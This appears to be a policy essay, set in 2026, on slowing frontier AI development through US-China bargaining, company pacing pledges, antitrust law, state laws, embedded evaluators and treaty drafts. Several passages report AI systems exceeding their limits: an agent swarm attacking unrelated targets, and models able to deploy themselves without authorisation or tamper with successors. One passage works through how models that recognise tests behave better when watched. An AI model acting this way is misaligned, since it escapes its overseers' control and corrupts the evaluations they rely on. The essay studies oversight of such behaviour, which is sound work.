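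The American objections fit deadlock better than fear of undetected breaches, although Fearon would expect vague talks like these from governments that doubt they could catch cheating. Trump wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent objected that China would not pause. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, rejected any drift towards "global governance". These are objections to having a limit, or doubts that China wants one. On the Chinese side, support for human control is compatible with almost any cap, including none. Governments also say less in public than in private, so secret offers are possible. The contest over terms that Fearon describes may still come, but there is little sign that it has started.

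### What other countries would want

Even a deal between the United States and China would need help from other governments. Those governments have said little in public about what they would want in return for joining, so the best guide is what they buy and sell.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are home to companies that make advanced chips, memory or the machines for producing them. A cap would reduce these companies' sales, and tracking chips from the factory would reveal their customers and production figures. The four governments could ask for compensation, guaranteed orders for permitted uses and a say in how the inspecting body handles the companies' data. They have leverage because inspectors can't count new chips without their cooperation. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix also have plants in China, so Taiwan and South Korea would want assurance that the treaty would protect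 those plants from further American export controls.

The cooperation of other countries that host data centres matters because a ban that ignored them would let the United States or China train models abroad. The United Arab Emirates has an agreement with Washington to build AI infrastructure, and American officials have scrutinised Malaysia and Singapore over Chinese companies' remote access to chips. These governments would probably accept inspectors in return for a reliable supply of chips for ordinary business.

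Most countries have no frontier developer to restrict. They would give up the chance to have one, much as countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to build them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could ask for similar benefits in return, such as cheap access to advanced models and help with testing them. Some might object to permanent exclusion for the same reason that China objects to second place. If the treaty reserved 14 of the 140 units under a freeze for other countries, the United States and China would also have to decide how many each gave up. The United States would give up 10 and China 4 if they contributed in proportion to their shares, or 7 each if they contributed equally.

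They would also want votes. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). That would give smaller countries a voice, but it is close to what Kratsios rejected. A commission of only the two powers would suit Washington better, but if each had a veto, a suspected violator could block any finding against itself. Neutral members could break the tie, but the two powers would have to agree on which countries were neutral.

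## Agreements among AI developers to slow down

The United States and China have not begun to bargain over a limit, but a few companies build nearly all frontier models. These companies could slow down without a treaty. In September 2026 the heads of the four biggest American laboratories said they wanted to slow down, though by early December they had not agreed on how much.

### What a delay costs each company

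Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of a challenger and both improve their models at the same speed. They could slow down under several rules:

| Rule | Leader's delay | Challenger's delay | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop for six months | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Nobody exceeds the leader's present model for six months | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Only the leader stops, for two months | 2 months | None | 2 months |

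The first two rules are the companies' versions of the freeze and the common cap. Both keep the frontier from advancing for six months, but the leader prefers the freeze and the challenger prefers the cap, so companies face a bargaining problem similar to the one between governments.

Even an equal delay can cost companies different amounts. A profitable leader can pay for a three-month pause out of its income. A challenger with $6 billion in cash that spends $1 billion a month more than it earns would use up half its cash and have no new model to show investors.

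An agreement to slow down is hard to enforce because a company that releases a better model while the others wait can take their customers, many of whom can switch suppliers quickly. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition drove much of their progress and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

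The evidence on whether investors punish delay is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the company's listing until at least 2027, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That suggests he expected public shareholders to be less patient. Anthropic did go public, and on 30 November it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence that investors accept delay, because it covers only one morning and Anthropic also proposed a law that would slow its rivals, which investors may have liked more than the delay.

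### The July statement and the September essay

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They made no commitments themselves, so there were none to check or break. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

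A statement like this can still change what rivals expect of one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of trust between two firms, such expectations can determine whether both stop or race. But even someone who intends to race loses nothing by signing, so the statement can have shifted those expectations only a little. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms for coordinating before the government got involved.

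On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

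The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei described pacing as taking "adequate time" to make models safe, with outsiders confirming it, but gave no number of months or measure of speed.

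The heads of rival companies responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. Both companies' specific promises were about access, and neither said how much it would slow down. Evaluators could report a broken promise, but the only penalty would be damage to the company's reputation. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed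 to restrain.

### What antitrust law allows

Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as "naked restraints", which are deals between competitors solely to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. Companies that developed a common test for dangerous abilities would probably have a good defence under that rule, but a promise between rivals to hold back better models looks much more like a restriction of output.

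A sincere concern for safety may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to slow down would rest on a similar claim, that competition makes AI dangerous.

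For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether such a pact should get special protection. Almost all of them opposed an exemption passed by Congress, and one noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that stifle competition. The most common view was that existing law can handle legitimate cooperation but that official guidance would help. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

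Such a letter would not stop private lawsuits, where a winning plaintiff can collect triple damages. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported one on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. The suit claims that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Four executives who publicly praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything, and companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently. But the suit gives each company a reason to make its promises alone and to avoid discussing with the others how long everyone should wait. Antitrust risk therefore makes bargaining harder. It also makes enforcement harder, because a private pact that fined its members for going too fast would look even more like a cartel.

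Efforts to obtain an antitrust exemption began before the essay. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in negotiations over the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption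 before working on safety.

Legislation would avoid most of this difficulty. American companies can legally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. A law would also bind developers that refused to join a private agreement.

### The White House Accord

The administration chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The first five develop frontier models, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips.

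According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the signatories promised four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Only the auditors come from outside the company. The accord sets no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and White House displeasure, which might matter if it wanted government contracts or export licences.

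The accord is hardly an agreement to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could develop models as fast as it could and still pass an audit of whether it had followed its own safety controls.

The promises became more definite on 3 December, when the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time would start work before anyone had settled what counts as a pass. The companies will also have a chance to influence the standards, and a clean audit will mean less if the standards are weak.

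### Amodei's second essay

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

On the fourth principle, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, Parekh reports, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would let it use its newest model for research on 76 of those days, and a 60-day wait on 30. With a 90-day wait, its research would always rely on a model at least one generation old.

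Anthropic's wait is only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everybody. That is how a company in a prisoners' dilemma would behave if it sincerely wanted to slow down, because it can be more cautious when its rivals must be cautious too. The decision also partly answers Sacks, since Anthropic has acted without waiting for the government. But Anthropic can reverse it, and Amodei writes only that he hopes to formalise such steps over time. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could presumably check whether it keeps to the 14 days, but the only penalty for failing to do so would again be damage to its reputation.

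A law with longer waits would give Chinese developers more time to catch up. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Finke puts that lead at around seven months. If each wait delayed American research by its full length, 90-day waits would use up the lead by the third model, while 14-day waits would take about 15 models. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could still work with older models during each wait, but the calculation shows why Amodei combines the proposal with export controls.

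Amodei also opposes two concessions that AI companies might be expected to seek in return for regulation. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees on both points. Liability could cost a company far more than a fine, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and a company could not pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

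### What state laws add

Three states have laws on frontier AI developers. The details below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | In effect from | Main duties | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
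| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No annual audit |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar to New York's | Every year from 2028 |

On paper, the accord is ahead of the state laws on auditing, because its signatories should have auditors a year before Illinois requires any audits. But the laws apply to every company that meets their criteria, including those that didn't sign the accord, and state officials can take violators to court.

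New York's fines are small compared with the revenue of the developers they cover. The state's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A company at the revenue threshold takes in $1 million every 17.5 hours and $3 million in about two days. If breaking the rules let it launch a product early and raised its revenue by just over a tenth for one week, the extra sales would cover the fine for a first violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $3 million in about half an hour.

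California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

Small fines may be enough for the duties that these laws impose. Publishing a safety framework costs little compared with a frontier training run, and a company caught hiding an incident would also face scrutiny from reporters and customers, and perhaps lawsuits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call these rules shallow, and shallow rules need little enforcement. None of the duties in the table limits how fast a company may develop its models. A 90-day wait would be a much deeper rule, and a $3 million fine would barely deter a company from breaking it.

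### Who would benefit from common rules

A leading company that helps write the rules may write them to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and calls the present race a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. The company had had two consecutive profitable quarters and was about to go public. Karpf therefore asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

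The September essay gives some support to this suspicion. It says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For the leading company, that means a rule like the first in the table of delays, under which everybody stops and the lead stays the same. An equal waiting period for every developer would have much the same effect. Audits also burden smaller companies more. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company at New York's threshold but only 0.01% of the revenue of one with $50 billion.

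Amodei would reply that common rules remove the penalty for caution. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to those that don't, but if all of them must wait, none gains by hurrying. Amodei also argues that a leader can improve the whole industry by example, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also leads others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even its best safety practices far from adequate.

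Karpf and Amodei could both be right, because a rule can make every company better off than an unrestricted race while giving the leader most of the benefit. The support from Musk, Altman and Hassabis suggests that Anthropic's rivals don't see a slowdown itself as a trick, although they endorsed the general idea, not specific terms. Anthropic has also accepted a delay of at least six weeks that its rivals have not matched, which would be odd if its only aim were to protect its lead.

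Karpf's criticism is therefore a much better reason for legislators to write the rules than for having no rules. Legislators could, for example, require the longest wait from whichever company has the most capable model. This would put the heaviest burden on the company whose model is probably the most dangerous, and let challengers catch up. But it would also give every company a reason to hide how capable its best model is, so it would require much better testing than an equal wait for all companies.

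### Agreed terms or enforcement

The companies have not yet agreed on terms, the first requirement for a slowdown. They have not settled whether to measure speed by training compute, by the time between models or by the amount of research that AI does. They also have not decided how long to wait or which developers to include. Auditors and evaluators are becoming available, but there is not yet a common limit on speed for them to check.

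The situation among AI companies looks different from the bargaining Fearon describes, because the companies have not publicly proposed competing deals. Antitrust law discourages them from discussing terms privately, and a voluntary promise is so easy to drop that they have little reason to argue over its exact wording.

Enforcement is also missing, but it would be much easier among American companies than between states. Congress could require inspections, set fines as a share of revenue and let courts collect them. No government can do the same to the United States or China. It is less clear whether Washington wants such a law, since the administration has preferred a voluntary accord and Trump has warned against regulation.

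Under Fearon's model, the companies would start arguing about terms if a bill with a fixed waiting period and serious fines advanced. Anthropic could support an equal wait for everyone, and its challengers could ask for a cap that let them catch up first. If they all accepted the same terms with little dispute, that would show that the main obstacle had been the lack of enforcement.

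## Agreements to share safety tests

AI companies have not agreed to limit the pace of frontier training, but some have tested each other's models and let outside evaluators into their offices. Sharing tests looks much easier to agree on than a limit, because a developer that shares a test can keep training and stay at the frontier. Under a training limit, each party gains only from what the others give up, whereas a developer can still use a test after sharing it. If five companies each develop one good test and share it with the others, each ends up with five.

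Agreements to share safety tests are harder to enforce than training limits. A secret training run needs chips and electricity that inspectors can look for, while withholding test results leaves almost no trace. The natural penalty, which is to stop sharing in return, is also weak because the other parties can't take back what they have already shared.

### Why rivals hold back what they know

In *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* (1994), the political scientist James Morrow argued that disputes over distribution interfere with pooling information. An arrangement can solve one of these problems, but not both.

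Suppose a leading developer and a challenger want a common rule that delays either models that are good at hacking or models that are good at biology. Hacking and biology are equally likely to be the greater danger, and each company gains 10 if the rule covers the greater one. The leader sells mainly coding tools, so it would gain an extra d if the rule delayed the biology models.

Only the leader has run a test, and it points to hacking as the greater danger. The test is right 80% of the time. If the leader reports this result and the challenger goes along, the leader expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it claims the test pointed to biology, it expects 0.2 × 10 + d = 2 + d. It therefore reports honestly only if d is at most 6. If the test were right only 60% of the time, the leader would be honest only if d were at most 2. When tests are less reliable, a smaller conflict of interest is enough to make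 the leader misreport.

A challenger that expects a lie will ignore the report. The companies could remove the reason to lie by choosing the rule before anyone runs a test, but the rule would then cover the wrong danger half the time. Paying the leader for its losses would not easily solve the problem either, because the leader would have a reason to exaggerate them.

In Fearon's model, states hold out because they expect a deal to last. Morrow's problem can arise even if the parties give no weight to the future, as in this example, where they choose only once.

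A rival that can repeat a test can catch a false report, but a developer can still publish its good results and withhold the bad ones. Withholding helps the developer less if others know that it ran the test. Suppose 20% of models would fail a test, and developers publish only passes. If everyone knows that a developer ran the test and it publishes nothing, they can infer that its model failed. If there is only a 50% chance that it ran the test, they can infer only a 33% chance that the model would fail. An outsider could therefore make hiding a bad result much less useful by confirming that the test took place.

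### Four things to share

Developers and governments can share test methods, results, model access, and incident reports. The rankings below are rough judgements. An exposure rank of 1 means that sharing the item reveals the least, and a breach rank of 1 means that a partner would notice a breach most easily.

| Shared item | What sharing can expose | Exposure | How a partner could notice a breach | Ease of noticing |
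|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Dangerous material in the test, and answers that a developer could train a model to give | 1 | By running the test, although it can't see tests that the owner keeps back | 2 |
| Incident reports | Weaknesses that attackers could use before anyone fixes them | 2 | Through a leak or an outside victim | 4 |
| Results | How capable a model is and where it is weak | 3 | By repeating the test, but only once the model is available | 3 |
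| Access to models | Training methods and unreleased abilities, and possibly the weights | 4 | By being refused | 1 |

A promise of access exposes the most but is the easiest to police. A promise to report incidents exposes less but is harder to police, because almost nobody outside a company can tell when a report is missing. OpenAI could hardly have concealed the Hugging Face incident, because its agents had attacked another company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard of it.

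Giving outside testers access to models also creates a safety risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside testers of hacking ability receive models with reduced safeguards, because they would learn little about what a model can do if it refused every request. These tests are also unusually likely to make a model look for ways around obstacles, including the limits of the test.

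### Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers, and both published their findings that August.

Both companies' models showed weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models or o3 to help with simulated misuse, including developing biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

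The companies gave up little in this exchange, because customers could already use all of these models. Neither company showed its rival an unreleased model, although OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August. Their commercial rivalry also continued. At the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

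A 2026 study went further by using an outside evaluator. METR, a non-profit, worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to examine what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small unauthorised deployments of themselves. An intermediary can examine unreleased models without passing them to a competitor. Companies can also accept a finding more easily when it applies to all of them, because it puts none at a disadvantage to the others.

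The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets companies share information they would rather not publish. In March 2025 its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that discovers a new way around safeguards can warn the others before criminals use it. Members have good reason to take part because the same method often works on several companies' models. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share or what they leave out.

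### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. In 2024 nine countries and the European Union founded a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not among the founders.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. A larger exercise in 2025 tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The AI system that graded the answers also disagreed with human graders more in some cases than in others, so a country that relied on automatic grading could pass a model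 that its own experts would fail.

A third exercise tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The institutes said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, not how capable the models were. This made cooperation easier, because sharing methods reveals the least. It also means that the exercises show little about whether governments would share an alarming result.

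Individual institutes have tested systems in more depth by working directly with a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with the American and British institutes. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, let an outsider take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company benefited directly from learning about the flaws and could fix them before they became public. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be much less welcome to the company.

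### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron produced a declaration covering all four kinds of sharing. Six countries and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. The new list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

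The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, as well as Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and China did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration therefore does not cover the two governments that matter most.

| Shared item | What the signatories promise | What limits the promise |
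|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Common standards and a public repository | It "could" include testing tools and protocols |
| Results | To publish findings in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Access to models | To support testing by independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reports | To share warnings of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |

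The declaration does not say who decides whether a finding is sensitive, so a company could withhold every bad result as sensitive without clearly breaking its word. It also sets no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked means of enforcement. Its firmest commitments are that developers will build ways to shut down their models and that governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The channels could help most with unreported incidents, because often only employees know about them.

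### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's public risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, are meant to solve this problem of selective sharing.

In Amodei's first essay, their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The second essay proposes making them a legal requirement, as one of five principles for legislation. It came out weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).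 The legal requirement would matter a great deal because a company can end a voluntary arrangement, unlike a bank, which can't send its regulator away.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside a company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Apollo, a non-profit that studies deceptive AI, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

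#### Access in practice

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). In October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of its compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see the withheld information and publish their conclusions. METR had already worked this way on a smaller scale for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), when its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

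OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. The details below come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Announced terms |
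|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), and its monitors | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
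| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, publishes some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This makes silence more informative, as in the example of the unpublished test.

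Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

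The complaints continued in December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he seems right. The evaluators' freedom to complain in public is the part of the arrangement working best.

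Access is of little use if the evaluator depends on the company. In September more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators that control what they publish, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. A company choosing a single evaluator could pick the most lenient one.

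### When a model suspects a test

Sharing test results honestly doesn't help much if the results are misleading. A model can often infer that it is being tested, for example from an email that looks invented or a temptation that seems too convenient. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research lists this awareness among the main limits of testing only a finished model.

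Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 96% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of them, one twenty-fifth of the rate in real use. A second model that behaves the same way but identifies only half of tests would misbehave in 5% of them. A partner comparing the two results would think the first model far safer, even though both are equally dangerous in use.

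The real distortion may be much smaller, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as usual. But the tester can't tell from the score alone, and neither can a partner who receives only the score. Sharing test transcripts and records of real work would help. One question in Apollo's pilot is whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, where there may be no test to recognise. Embedded evaluators can examine such evidence, but a rival or foreign government would seldom receive it.

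### What limits sharing

Enforcement is the main obstacle to agreements between rival companies and between governments to share safety tests. Nobody can easily detect an unreported incident or an unpublished result, so the parties promise only what they would probably share anyway, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call a shallow agreement. A promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings leaves little to bargain over, because each signatory can interpret it as it likes.

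By contrast, evaluators on site at OpenAI notice at once when the company refuses them something, and the disputes there are over terms, such as which training run they may study and whom they may question. This resembles the shift that Fearon predicts when monitoring improves, although Apollo and OpenAI are not rivals dividing a gain. OpenAI can also do without Apollo more easily than Apollo can study OpenAI's models without permission. A law that guaranteed access would change that balance.

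Morrow's problem has been mild so far because a bad result usually leads only to some embarrassment and a repair. It would become much worse if developers had to slow down after bad results. A developer that faced a 90-day wait whenever its model failed a hacking test would have reason to run an easier test or report the result late. Unless outsiders ran the tests, the limit would make the results less reliable, which would in turn weaken the limit.

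### Whether shared tests would help with limits

Shared testing methods could still make a later limit on training easier to write. The United States and China have not defined the danger that would justify slowing down, and a common test could give them a definition that both can check. Exchanging methods would be a sensible first step for the two governments because it exposes the least and neither would have to give the other's inspectors access to its models. It could also show them which failures worry both sides.

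Embedded evaluators could also help enforce training limits. Checking a limit would require the compute records that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish. An evaluator who could see them might confirm that a run stayed below the cap without revealing its size to competitors. Shih and colleagues expect that verification could make more US-China cooperation possible, but neither country is likely to trust evaluators the other has chosen.

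Sharing results is riskier. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals who learn that they are close together cut safety to win. A result that showed China catching up could lead Washington to do the same, and one that showed a wide American lead could make Beijing less willing to accept a freeze. Neutral evaluators could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each country's models had crossed a set threshold. The two governments would have to agree on the threshold, and each would prefer a test that its own models could pass.

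## Proposed treaties, and how each sets duration and exit

No government has published the text of a limit on AI training, but several researchers have. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has fifteen articles with commentary. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario built around Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that the group recommends but does not predict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of controls called the Compute Pause Button. Finke assumes a compute limit like the MIRI draft's and asks how it should end.

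| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Pause Button | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | The speed and methods of frontier development | Training runs above a threshold | Training runs above a threshold |
| Who verifies | The United States and China, with a joint technical body | National regulators, with each government checking the other | Regulators and auditors | Left to other work |
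| Who punishes | Any member | Either power, by destroying the other's compute | Regulators, and limits built into chips | Mainly the damage to a violator's reputation |
| How it divides gains | Members keep their chips and existing models | Published research helps followers catch up | Left to diplomats | Outside its subject |
| Duration | Unlimited | From 2029 until superintelligence in 2040 | Temporary | Five years, with a possible two more |
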